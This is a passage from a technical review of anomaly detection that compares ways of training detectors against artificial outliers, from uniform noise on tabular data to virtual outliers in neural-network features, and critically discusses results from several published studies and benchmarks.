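Lau and colleagues extend this theory to cases where the designer has examples of some anomalies but not others. They add uniform artificial outliers to the known anomalies and argue that this makes the classifier easier to learn. In one of their examples, known anomalies lie between 0 and 0.5 and normal inputs between 0.5 and 1, with triangular densities that peak at 0.25 and 0.75. Without artificial outliers, the ideal probability of being normal jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and no continuous function can match it closely near the jump. If uniform outliers make up half of the anomalous class, and the two classes are equally common, the probability instead rises continuously from 0 at 0.5 to 0.89 at 0.75 and falls back to 0 at 1. It also ranks normal inputs by density instead of being 1 for all of them.

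Lau and colleagues conclude that a jump prevents effective learning, but they show only that their error bound becomes uninformative. In the triangular example, the continuous score x − 0.5 separates the two classes without error. The stronger reason to add uniform outliers comes from their blood-pressure example, where the outliers let the detector reject a reading that was rare among both healthy and sick patients.

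The paper's convergence theorem has the same exponents as the one by Zhou and colleagues, but the rate depends on the size of the smallest sample among the normal points, known anomalies and artificial outliers. With 50,000 normal points and 50 known anomalies, the guaranteed rate is the one for a sample of 50. The theorem therefore does not show that known anomalies speed up learning. The paper also prints the inequality that links region error to excess risk in the wrong direction, although its conclusion needs the upper bound that Steinwart and colleagues proved.

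The experiments used five data sets of network traffic, thyroid tests, heart recordings, product images and text. Adding artificial outliers to a plain neural classifier improved average precision on 19 of 24 kinds of anomaly absent from training and 5 of 7 kinds present in it. The table gives results on NSL-KDD, where the known anomalies were privilege-escalation attacks, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers. The last column comes from the earlier experiment, which used a similar network and no known attacks.

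| Attack | Guessing | Known attacks only | Known attacks and artificial outliers | Artificial outliers only (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.793 | 0.907 |
| Probing | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.649 | 0.937 |
| Remote access | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.609 | 0.389 |
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.486 | 0.028 |

Training on known attacks alone gave worse results than guessing for denial of service and probing. Adding artificial outliers largely corrected this, but training on artificial outliers alone did even better on these two types. Including known attacks seems to have shifted the boundary towards privilege escalation and remote access and worsened results on the other two types, though other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

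The benefit also depended on the detector. Artificial outliers improved two other classifier-based methods on 16 and 19 of the 24 unseen kinds. They improved DeepSAD, which first trains a network to compress and reconstruct its inputs, on only 9.

One artificial outlier for every thousand real points gave most of the gain on NSL-KDD. It raised average precision on probing attacks from 0.180 to 0.651, about the same as with equal numbers of artificial and real points. The convergence bound is much weaker for so few outliers, so it is a poor guide to how many were needed here. Adding more lowered average precision on the known attack, which was 0.609 with no artificial outliers and 0.298 with 20 per real point.

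## How accurate the regions are on tabular data

El-Yaniv and Nisenson do not test the grid method in their main text, and their numerical figures are for a discrete version of the game between learner and adversary. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from closely related methods, mostly classifiers trained against artificial outliers drawn uniformly from a box, a sphere or balls around the training points.

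Researchers test these classifiers on synthetic data or on data with labelled anomalies. When they generate the normal data themselves, they know the density or can draw as many fresh points as they like, so they can measure how well a rule approximates the true level set. This doesn't show whether real anomalies have low density. With labelled anomalies, they can count how many the rule accepts, but a high count can come from either a badly estimated level set or anomalies that lie where normal inputs are common.

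### Synthetic data and network traffic

Steinwart and colleagues built two synthetic problems with ten measurements per point. In the first, each measurement was the average of two to five random numbers between 0 and 1. The data were nearly bell-shaped, and measurements that shared some of the same random numbers were correlated. In the second, they added 1 to the last measurement of about half the points, which split the data into two clusters. They trained on 1,000 normal points and 2,000 uniform artificial outliers, and tested on 100,000 of each, which was enough to measure the classification risk very accurately.

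They compared their support vector machine, which was trained against the artificial outliers, with a one-class support vector machine, a single bell curve fitted to the data, and a mixture of several bell curves. They used artificial outliers to choose the settings of all four methods, so the comparison shows the effect of also training on them.

The single bell curve and the mixture did best on the first problem, and the mixture did best on the second, as expected, because these models assume roughly the right shape. A ten-dimensional bell curve has only 65 numbers to estimate, so 1,000 points are plenty. The classifier came next at most density levels. The one-class machine was clearly worse at low levels, where a rule rejects few normal inputs, and the gap was larger on the second problem and with smaller training sets. Low levels matter most in practice, because at high levels a rule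 rejects too many normal inputs for anomalies to count as rare.

A kernel density estimate did substantially worse than all four methods. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) gives a general reason: the amount of data such estimates need grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

For a third problem, Steinwart and colleagues recorded 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one working computer. They summarised each hour with 12 measurements, such as the number of sessions and the number of different addresses contacted, which gave 11,664 points. The classifier and the mixture had nearly identical risks, and both did much better than the one-class machine and the single bell curve at nearly all levels. The exception was a level of 0.05, where the mixture chosen on the validation data had only one bell curve and lost its advantage.

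This experiment had no labelled attacks, so it shows that the classifier's regions were small for their false-positive rates but not that they would exclude intruders. The plotted regions fill between about a millionth and a hundredth of the space. The smallest sizes are uncertain because a region that fills 0.001% of the space contains, on average, only one of the 100,000 uniform test points. Steinwart and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison may penalise the one-class machine, which is not based on a reference distribution.

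### Five data sets with a second class

Davenport and colleagues used five data sets made for two-class problems. They trained on one class as the normal data and held out the other as anomalies. The sets have 2 to 20 measurements per input and only 140 to 400 training points, counting both classes. They repeated each experiment on 30 random splits and aimed for a region that holds 90% of normal inputs. Their classifier makes yes-or-no decisions, so they tried many settings. Among those with an estimated false-positive rate of at most 10%, they chose the one that accepted the fewest artificial outliers.

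On the two-dimensional "banana" data, with independent uniform outliers, the classifier's regions held 89.5% of normal inputs on average, compared with 81.1% for the one-class machine's. The classifier's regions were also slightly smaller, covering 37% of the box rather than 38%. The one-class results varied far more between splits, with a spread of 25 percentage points compared with 3 for the classifier. These spreads must be standard deviations, although Davenport and colleagues call them standard errors. A standard error of 25 points over 30 splits would imply a standard deviation of 137 points, which is impossible for a share.

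Davenport and colleagues score each region by adding its volume to ten times any shortfall below 90% in the share of normal inputs it accepts. A region that accepts only 80% of normal inputs therefore scores at least 1, which is at least as bad as accepting the whole box. On the banana dataset, the one-class machine averaged 1.36 and the classifier 0.53, but the medians were closer, at 0.50 and 0.42, because the one-class machine was adequate on a typical split and failed badly on a few. Davenport and colleagues suspect that the classifier does better partly because its errors are easier to estimate, which makes its settings easier to choose.

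They write that the classifier always beat the one-class machine on this score when the artificial outliers came from thinned balls around the training points, but by the averages in their table, it did so on four of the five data sets. The exception was "ringnorm", where the best one-class score was 0.053 and the classifier's was 0.058, a difference well within the spread between splits.

The next table gives the classifier's results with ball sampling. The last column is for the same kind of classifier trained on real examples of both classes.

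| Data set | Measurements | Normal inputs rejected | Share of the box accepted | Miss rate | Miss rate with both real classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 10% | 35% | 19% | 12% |
| Thyroid | 5 | 13% | 29% | 3% | 3% |
| Breast-cancer | 9 | 7% | 0.7% | 77% | 69% |
| Heart | 13 | 8% | 0.2% | 61% | 23% |
| Ringnorm | 20 | 6% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

If the second class were uniform over the box, the miss rate would equal the share of the box accepted. On banana, thyroid and ringnorm, the miss rate was below that share, so the uniform assumption was pessimistic. On heart, the region filled 0.2% of the box but accepted 61% of the second class, a miss rate about 300 times higher than the assumption predicts.

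On heart, larger regions accepted less of the other class. With independent uniform outliers, the region filled 14% of the box and accepted 41% of the other class. With thinned outliers from the whole box, it filled 50% and accepted 28%. These two regions also rejected more normal inputs (12% and 17%, against 8%), which may explain part of the improvement. On thyroid, two regions of similar size had very different miss rates. The region from independent outliers filled 32% of the box and accepted 24% of the other class, while the one from ball sampling filled 29% and accepted 3%.

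A region can hold the intended share of normal inputs in a very small volume and still have a high miss rate, because the miss rate depends only on the parts of the box where the other class occurs, while volume weights all parts equally.

The classifier trained on both classes helps show how much of a miss rate is avoidable. On heart it accepted 23% of the other class, so most of the 61% miss rate came from having no examples of that class. On breast-cancer it accepted 69%, which suggests the two classes overlap too much for any rule of this kind to separate them well. Davenport and colleagues conclude that the uniform assumption is often reasonable, because the two miss rates were comparable on three of the five data sets, but only two of those, thyroid and ringnorm, also had low miss rates.

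Heart and breast-cancer are also the only two sets with discrete measurements. Davenport and colleagues suspect these measurements made sampling methods based on ordinary distance work less well. On breast-cancer, the region learned with thinned outliers covered 90% of the space, but 17% of normal inputs still fell outside it.

### Which class counts as normal

The 1% miss rate that Davenport and colleagues measured on ringnorm is possible only if the narrower of its two classes is the normal one. Both classes are 20-dimensional bell curves with nearby centres, but one is twice as wide as the other. The smallest region that holds 90% of the narrow class is a ball, and only about 0.3% of the wide class falls inside it, because nearly all the points of a wide bell curve in 20 dimensions lie far from its centre. If the wide class is normal instead, the corresponding ball contains practically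 all of the narrow class, so the miss rate is close to 100% even if the level set is estimated perfectly.

Tax and Duin met the unfavourable case in real images. They trained a one-class detector, which fits the tightest sphere it can around the normal data in a transformed space, on small patches of one texture and tested it on patches of another. For one pair of textures, it rejected 8% of the normal patches and accepted 99% of the others. A mixture of bell curves accepted practically all the patches of the other texture. The normal texture showed long straws and the other showed shorter straws, and patches of the other texture formed a tight cluster inside the normal data. The results were much better when Tax and Duin swapped the two textures.

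### Measuring volume with uniform points

The same texture experiments show where uniform points stop being useful for measuring volume. Tax and Duin used 100,000 artificial outliers to choose the detector's settings, not to train it. They minimised the average of the share of normal patches rejected and the share of artificial outliers accepted. Each patch had 256 pixel values, which they compressed to fewer measurements. The table gives the results for an easier pair of textures.

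| Measurements kept | Source of artificial outliers | Artificial outliers accepted | Normal patches rejected | Other texture accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Sphere | 0.00% | 4.9% | 42% |
| 35 | Sphere | 1.4% | 3.0% | 40% |
| 12 | Sphere | 5.0% | 6.5% | 16% |
| 12 | Box | 0.01% | 1.6% | 51% |

With 160 measurements, almost no artificial outliers fell inside any reasonable region, so the measured volume was zero for both tight and loose regions, and nothing pushed the search towards tighter ones. The box caused the same problem with only 12 measurements.

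The failure came mainly from the choice of settings. When Tax and Duin set the detector by hand to reject about 10% of normal patches, it accepted only 15% of the other texture with all 160 measurements, and about 10% with 12. Setting the false-positive rate directly avoids much of the problem, but choosing among regions with the same rate still requires some measure of their size.

*Novelty Detection Model Selection Using Volume Estimation* (2005) also chooses among detectors by volume, but gets round the limit by estimating the volume with a randomised algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of measurements.

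### Comparing ways to make artificial outliers

Steinbuss and Böhm ran a much larger comparison for their survey. They used 16 benchmark data sets with 5 to 166 measurements, 11 ways of making artificial outliers and three kinds of support vector machine, and repeated each combination 20 times. They trained on 70% of the normal points plus an equal number of artificial outliers, and tested on the remaining normal points plus either real or artificial outliers. They scored each detector by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between its yes-or-no decisions and the true labels. It is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for guessing.

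The second column below gives the median grade of detectors trained with each kind of outlier. The third shows how the grade changed with the number of measurements, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last gives the median grade when detectors were tested on the outliers, so a high value means the outliers were easy to detect.

| Outliers | Grade when used for training | Correlation with number of measurements | Grade when used as the test |
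|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bell curve for each measurement | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Balls around training points | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| Uniform in a box | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.84 |
| Uniform in a sphere | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.81 |
| Far from the mean in every measurement | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.88 |
| Real outliers | – | – | 0.18 |

Uniform outliers were easy to detect and made poor training data, especially with many measurements. Outliers close to the normal data were harder to detect and usually made better training data. This agrees with the geometric argument against boxes. A detector that catches nearly all uniform outliers in testing may still catch few real ones.

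The training grades combine tests on real and artificial outliers, so the gap between 0.49 and 0.21 does not measure the difference on real outliers alone. They are also based on yes-or-no decisions at the classifier's default cutoff, and a calibrated threshold might recover some of the loss from uniform outliers.

The best training outliers in the survey came from a simple density fitted to the normal data. Hempstalk and colleagues also use this kind of density, but they multiply the classifier's odds by it, which the survey did not do. On standard data sets and typing data, they found that this combination can beat both the simple density and the classifier alone.

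The choice of classifier mattered little in the survey. Mean grades were 0.31 for a tuned two-class machine, 0.30 for a one-class machine tuned on the same artificial outliers and 0.29 for an untuned two-class machine. Steinbuss and Böhm note that Davenport and colleagues' smaller study found a clearer advantage for two-class machines.

*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (Sipple, 2020) reports much better results for uniform outliers. Random forests and neural networks trained against points from a slightly enlarged box ranked anomalies significantly better than leading detectors of the time, both on benchmark data and on readings from climate-control devices. Google then used the neural-network version to monitor more than 15,000 devices in 145 office buildings. The results may disagree with the survey's partly because Sipple measured how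 well the scores rank inputs, which does not depend on a cutoff, while the survey measured decisions at one cutoff.

Sipple's explanation of why the method works conflicts with the density argument. Sipple treats artificial outliers that land among normal inputs as labelling errors, and considers it an advantage that these errors vanish as the number of measurements grows. But without that overlap, a classifier can learn only roughly where the normal data end. This may be enough when failing devices produce readings far outside the normal range.

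### Do uniform outliers resemble real ones?

Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) tested the uniform assumption more directly in a companion study, *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*. They took 19 real data sets with labelled outliers and replaced the outliers with synthetic ones. They then trained a random forest to separate the synthetic outliers from the normal points, and tested it on real outliers. The more the synthetic outliers resemble real ones, the less accuracy the forest should lose.

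When they fitted distributions to the real outliers, accuracy fell only slightly with mixtures of bell curves and with a more flexible model of how the measurements depend on one another. The uniform distribution fitted poorly, so they conclude that uniform outliers do not represent real ones well.

Steinbuss and Böhm then made outliers without looking at the real ones. Some were drawn from the normal clusters with a wider spread, some had normal values in each measurement but no correlations between measurements, and some were uniform over a slightly enlarged box. All three kinds lowered accuracy a good deal, but the uniform ones lowered it least. Steinbuss and Böhm suggest that training against uniform outliers makes the forest a good detector of low density. Artificial outliers can therefore be useful for training even if they look nothing like the anomalies the system will be given.

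In a second experiment, they also generated the normal points, using distributions fitted to the real data. Because they knew both densities, they could compute ideal scores without estimation error. One ideal score compares the density of outliers with that of normal inputs, and another uses the normal density alone. The performance gap between these two comes from not knowing where outliers occur, and the gap between the second and a trained detector comes from estimating the density from data. Tests on labelled anomalies measure only the sum of the two gaps.

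The score that used both densities detected outliers best on average, and the normal density alone came second. The two scores rank inputs identically when the outliers are uniform, as the odds formula implies, and uniform outliers were also the easiest to detect. A kernel density estimate followed the true density closely but did not detect outliers best.

The best detector depended on the kind of outlier. On real and uniform outliers, the isolation forest and a method based on distances to nearest neighbours did well. On outliers with normal values but no correlations, the isolation forest did barely better than guessing. The best detector for these was a version of the local outlier factor, which compares the density at a point with the density around its five nearest neighbours.

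### Benchmarks in 2026

Recent comparisons mostly leave out the plain classifier trained on uniform noise. In *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) tested 18 detectors, none of them such a classifier, on the 47 data sets of ADBench, a standard collection. Their results do show how well other low-density methods perform. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal input, which is 50% for guessing.

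| Detector | Clean training data | Training data containing anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned TabPFN (FOCUS) | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| TabPFN without fine-tuning (ZEN) | 85.2% | 79.7% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 73.9% |
| Isolation forest | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | 75.6% | 70.1% |

TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on many synthetic tables. Bershtman and Cohen use it to turn each input into a list of features, then measure the distances to the nearest normal inputs in that feature space. With clean training data, this hardly improves on measuring distances between the original inputs, which had the best average rank of all 18 detectors. The distance to the nearest neighbours is a simple measure of density, so one of the oldest ways to reject low-density inputs was still competitive in October 2026. *ICLAD* (2026) also cites several studies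 in which deep networks did not consistently beat strong classical methods on tabular data.

Bershtman and Cohen use uniform points for a different purpose. They add points drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 to the table that TabPFN reads, to keep its features on a similar scale. In a test with anomalies in the training data, this raised the AUROC by 0.9 percentage points, from 74.1%.

Anomalies in the training data hurt the nearest-neighbour method more than any other detector in the table, because a new anomaly close to an old one no longer looks unusual. A classifier trained against artificial outliers could have the same problem, since every training point is labelled as real. If the old anomalies form a cluster, the classifier should give that cluster a high score.

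Some older ADBench results may also be too favourable. Bershtman and Cohen found that the official code duplicates the points of the 12 smallest data sets before splitting them, so most test points in those sets have an exact copy in the training data. They corrected this in their own comparison.

An AUROC also summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a designer needs the miss rate at one of them. Lau and colleagues avoid the measure because it tends to be too optimistic. If the scores of normal inputs and of anomalies follow equally wide bell curves, an AUROC of 85%, about the best in this benchmark, means that a rule with a 5% false-positive rate misses 57% of anomalies.

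## Artificial outliers for images and neural-network features

Uniform artificial outliers have a further weakness when the inputs are images. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, and nearly every possible combination of them looks like television static. Designers have instead used real photographs of other things as outliers, or placed artificial points among the features that a neural network computes from an image.

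### Why noise is a weak second class

A network can tell random noise from photographs by a single statistic, the average absolute difference between neighbouring pixels. If every pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, this average is about 0.33 and varies little between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. In photographs it is usually much smaller. A classifier that measures only this statistic can separate noise from photographs almost perfectly, yet it may give a cat and a truck the same score. Training then has little error left to correct, so the classifier need not learn what distinguishes one kind of photograph from another.

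Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured how much training on noise helps a network reject other images. They trained networks to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and trucks. One network also learned to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images. This noise was harder than plain static because half of it was made by shuffling the pixels of real photographs and all of it was blurred. They trained another network on adversarial noise, made by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from other images by the network's confidence.

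| Foreign images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Adversarial noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial noise | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

Noise training considerably improved the detection of house numbers but not of photographs of other objects. At a 5% false-positive rate, the miss rate on CIFAR-100, which contains 100 other classes of object, was 71.5% before noise training and 72.0% after. Ordinary noise training did not protect even against altered noise.

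In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tried photographs distorted by noise as the second class. They report that the classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and detected new outliers no better than before.

### Scores far from all training points

Training does not directly constrain the score for inputs far from both the real and the artificial points. Hein and colleagues proved how the score behaves there in networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

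Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. A straight path away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each class's output changes at a constant rate, and the output with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. The probability of that class therefore tends to 1. This holds in almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the same region.

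When the two classes are real points and artificial outliers, the winning class may be "real". In the earlier example with density p(x) = 2x between 0 and 1, the ideal log odds are ln(2x), which reach 0.69 at x = 1 with a slope of 1. If a ReLU network continues in a straight line at that slope, its log odds at x = 10 are 9.69, which means a probability above 0.9999 of being real. The most common normal inputs, near x = 1, get a probability of only about 0.67.

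Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 8.1. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. After training on adversarial noise, the network was more than 95% confident on 3.4% of the images.

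Rescaling the network's probabilities after training cannot solve the problem, because the most remote inputs still get the highest confidence. One alternative is a radial basis function network, which sums bump-shaped functions centred on the training points. These functions approach zero far from all the training points, and Hein and colleagues prove that every class gets nearly the same probability there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network, adds an extra class, and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

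El-Yaniv and Nisenson's grid method handles remote inputs with an explicit coverage rule that rejects anything in an empty cell. A grid over pixels would reject almost every new photograph, so a designer working with images would more plausibly reduce each image to fewer measurements and reject it if they lie too far from the nearest training points. This rule catches remote inputs but misses an unfamiliar object whose measurements are close to those of familiar ones.

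### Real photographs as the second class

Hendrycks and colleagues had more success with outlier exposure, which trains a network on real examples as outliers. They took photographs from a large web collection, removed those that appear in CIFAR, and trained the network to give every class equal probability on the rest. With the threshold set to catch 95% of foreign images, this training reduced the share of normal CIFAR-10 photographs rejected from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over several kinds of foreign image. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the share fell from 62.7% to 38.5%.

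Web photographs have the same smooth surfaces and sharp edges as normal images, so the network has to distinguish them by content. They also become the reference distribution, so a classifier trained against them rejects images that are more typical of the web than of the normal class, whether or not those images are rare among normal ones.

In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021, first released in 2020), Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues tested whether a plain classifier is enough to detect anomalies. They treated each class of photographs in turn as normal and the other classes as anomalies. They trained the classifier on normal photographs, along with random photographs from classes that did not appear in the test.

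They expected a plain classifier to do badly because its accepted region can extend indefinitely on one side of a flat boundary. For comparison, they built a one-class version that accepts an input only if the network's output falls within a ball around a central point. The plain classifier did slightly better on both main benchmarks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (30 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 96.1% | 97.7% |
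| One-class version with a ball | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Best earlier method using outlier photographs | 95.6% | 85.7% |

The best earlier method without outlier photographs reached a mean AUROC of 90.1% on CIFAR-10. The plain classifier beat all the earlier methods on ImageNet with only 64 outlier photographs, and was competitive on CIFAR-10 with 128. These results seem to conflict with the idea, which Steinwart and colleagues share, that anomalies are too scattered for a few examples to represent them.

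Ruff and colleagues suggest that each photograph contains many informative examples, from fine texture to whole shapes. When they blurred the 64 outlier photographs to remove fine detail, performance dropped quickly, and with enough blurring the one-class version did better. On images of handwritten digits, which have little fine detail, the one-class version did better at every level of blurring.

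The outlier photographs and the test anomalies belonged to different classes, but both were ordinary photographs of natural scenes and objects. The experiment therefore shows that a few photographs can represent many others. It does not show how the classifier would treat an X-ray or a blank frame from a broken camera.

### Virtual outliers in feature space

When suitable photographs are unavailable, a designer can create outliers from feature values, the numbers in a network's second-to-last layer. There are far fewer features than pixels, and the network has discarded much of the detail that its task does not need. *VOS* (Virtual Outlier Synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to networks that locate and name objects in street scenes and everyday photographs.

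1. The designer records the features of each labelled training object and computes the mean for each class. One covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, serves all classes.
2. The means and the matrix define one bell curve per class. The designer draws random points from each curve and keeps only those where its density is below a small level ε. These points are the virtual outliers.
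3. The network's last layer converts each real or virtual point into class outputs f₁ to f_K. The designer combines them into an energy, −ln(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K), which is low when at least one class has a strong output.
4. A small additional network converts the energy into a probability that the point is real. It trains on real and virtual points while the main network continues to learn its usual task.
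5. After training, the designer sets the threshold so that 95% of normal objects pass.

A detector trained with virtual outliers on everyday objects from PASCAL VOC accepted as normal 47.5% of foreign objects from one collection and 51.3% from another. The rates were 56.9% and 58.7% for the energy score without virtual outliers, and 60.9% and 60.0% for a method that generated outliers as images. Virtual outliers did not reduce accuracy on normal objects.

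The ideal score for the classifier in step 4 depends on p/u. Suppose there is one class and the bell curve fits it perfectly. Virtual outliers occur only where the density is below ε, and there they follow the same curve as the real points, so p/u is constant. Everywhere else, p/u is infinite. The ideal score therefore has only two values, one for the centre of the class and one for its edge. Any finer ranking comes from how the trained network happens to vary between these values, so the density theory does not justify a threshold at an arbitrary tolerance.

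*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) defends virtual outliers as a way to avoid the effort of collecting real ones. However, the method depends on the fitted bell curves. If a class forms a bent or hollow shape in feature space, points with low probability under its curve may fall among real ones, and points near the curve's centre may be unlike any real object.

### Low-variance directions

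Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, make outliers by moving away from each class mean along directions in which normal features hardly vary. For each class, they use principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions ordered by variance, then set aside the leading ones that together account for about 90% of the variance.

To decide how far to move, they measure each held-out normal point's Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations along each direction. They place outliers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those distances. Suppose a class follows a bell curve with standard deviations of 10 along one direction and 1 along the other. Outliers along the narrow direction lie 2.4 to 3.0 units from the mean, although a normal point can easily be 20 units away along the wide direction.

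This use of percentiles borrows from conformal calibration but has no coverage guarantee, because the network changes during training and the held-out points influence those changes. It also does not ensure that the outliers are hard to recognise. The main experiments use 128 features. If these followed a bell curve, a normal point at the 95th percentile of distance would be about 12.5 standard deviations from the mean, with that distance spread over all 128 directions. An outlier at the same distance along a single direction would be 12.5 standard deviations out in that direction, where normal points rarely exceed four, so the classifier could recognise it from that direction alone.

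Karzanov and Detyniecki tested the method on foreign images that closely resemble normal ones: digits in the wrong colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial objects and eye scans showing other diseases. NCIS, the strongest competitor, generates outlier images with a diffusion model. The table gives AUROCs, with the last column averaged over five runs of a separate test.

| Data | No outliers | VOS | NCIS | New method, main result | New method, five runs |
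|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 85.6% | 94.7% | 96.7% | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Dog breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Industrial defects | 94.9% | 80.4% | 96.5% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Eye scans | 69.7% | 70.5% | 75.3% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| Average | 84.6% | 86.2% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The new method ranks first in the main results, but its average over repeated runs is slightly below the NCIS figure. For eye scans and industrial defects, the gap between the last two columns is several times the standard deviation between runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The lead over NCIS is therefore uncertain, but both columns show an improvement over training without outliers. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the new method and VOS were almost level, at 94.3% and 94.1%.

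At a 5% false-positive rate, the main result for eye scans still has a 73% miss rate. The dog test is easier, but its results are harder to interpret because it has only 100 normal test images and the threshold depends on about five of them.

Karzanov and Detyniecki also tried conformal p-values after training, with separate calibration data. On dog breeds, the AUROC was 50% for two versions and 2.4% for a third, which they blame on small calibration sets. Coarse p-values with many ties could explain the 50%, but 2.4% means the score ranked nearly every pair backwards. A sign error could cause this, and the energy does have opposite signs in the printed training loss and the detection rule.

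Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, object to any fixed rule for placing outliers. Their method, for graph data such as molecules, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to search feature space for useful locations. The agent loses reward for entering clusters of normal points and cannot leave a sphere that encloses them all. The method had the best results on 12 of 25 benchmarks. The reward depends on distances to cluster centres, so the method still includes the designer's idea of where outliers belong.

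### How many outliers, and how varied

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, made artificial outliers by editing images. They asked ChatGPT to name objects that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to paint them into street photographs. A second model checked each painted object and corrected its outline. They then trained a detector with one extra class for all unusual objects.

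To study the effect of quantity, they kept the number of images fixed and varied the share of the painted images they used. The table gives average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and outlines objects more accurately. Each column shows scores for one share of the painted images, and the first three rows are for real unusual objects in three test collections.

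| Objects tested | None | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 12.0 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| RoadAnomaly | 2.4 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 26.0 |
| LostAndFound | 5.2 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Normal objects | 40.4 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 38.7 |

Using a quarter of the painted images gave most of the benefit and barely lowered performance on normal objects. Using all of them added another 2.3 points on each of RoadObstacle and LostAndFound but nothing on RoadAnomaly, and lowered performance on normal objects by a further 1.3 points.

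Ilyas and colleagues tested the effect of variety by removing 20 of the 90 kinds of painted object. When they removed kinds that also occur in the tests, one detector lost at most 1.5 points. A second detector lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but it lost 4.1 when the 20 removed kinds occurred in none of the tests. Having many kinds of outlier therefore seems to matter more than including the kinds that occur in the tests, at least among objects on a road.

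Accurate labels mattered more than either. The image generator sometimes produced a new car instead of something unusual, so 1,307 cars were initially labeled as outliers. Correcting these labels raised average precision on cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

The study also shows a limit of virtual outliers for object detection. Trained on the same street scenes, VOS found 2.9% of the unusual objects in RoadObstacle, while the detector trained on painted objects found 85.2%. VOS scores only objects that the detector has already located, and detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background, so improving the rejection score cannot recover the objects that the detector misses.

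### What low density means in feature space

A rule based on a network's features rejects an input when those features are rare, so what it rejects depends on what the network has learned to represent. Suppose each input has two measurements, both between 0 and 1 for normal inputs, and the network's task depends only on the first. If the features keep the first measurement and drop the second, an input of (0.5, 40) has the same features as (0.5, 0.5). Even with a perfect density estimate in feature space, the rule accepts both inputs, although (0.5, 40) is far outside the support of the normal inputs.

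Calibration still controls the false-positive rate, but the convergence theorems can at best describe the low-density region of the neural-network features rather than of the images. High benchmark scores show only that the features separate two particular collections of images, so the accepted region may still not match the support of the normal images.

Li and colleagues used a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks to demonstrate the problem. The network never had to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for dogs overlapped those for cats almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the normal images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

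Irrelevant differences can also obscure useful ones. On networks trained on ImageNet, choosing the best number of feature directions for each set of foreign images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But this choice requires foreign examples, and directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others. In another test, as Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a density model of the normal features, its detection of foreign images steadily improved.

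Defenders of feature-based detection reply that better scores and better features can reduce these errors. *CORE* (2026) points out that class outputs use only the part of the features that lines up with the network's last layer, so a score based on those outputs cannot detect differences in the rest. It combines the network's confidence with a second score for the remaining part. Li and colleagues had tested earlier combinations of this kind, which helped for some networks and data sets but not consistently. Their tests do not cover *CORE*, but no combination of scores can recover a difference that is missing from the features.

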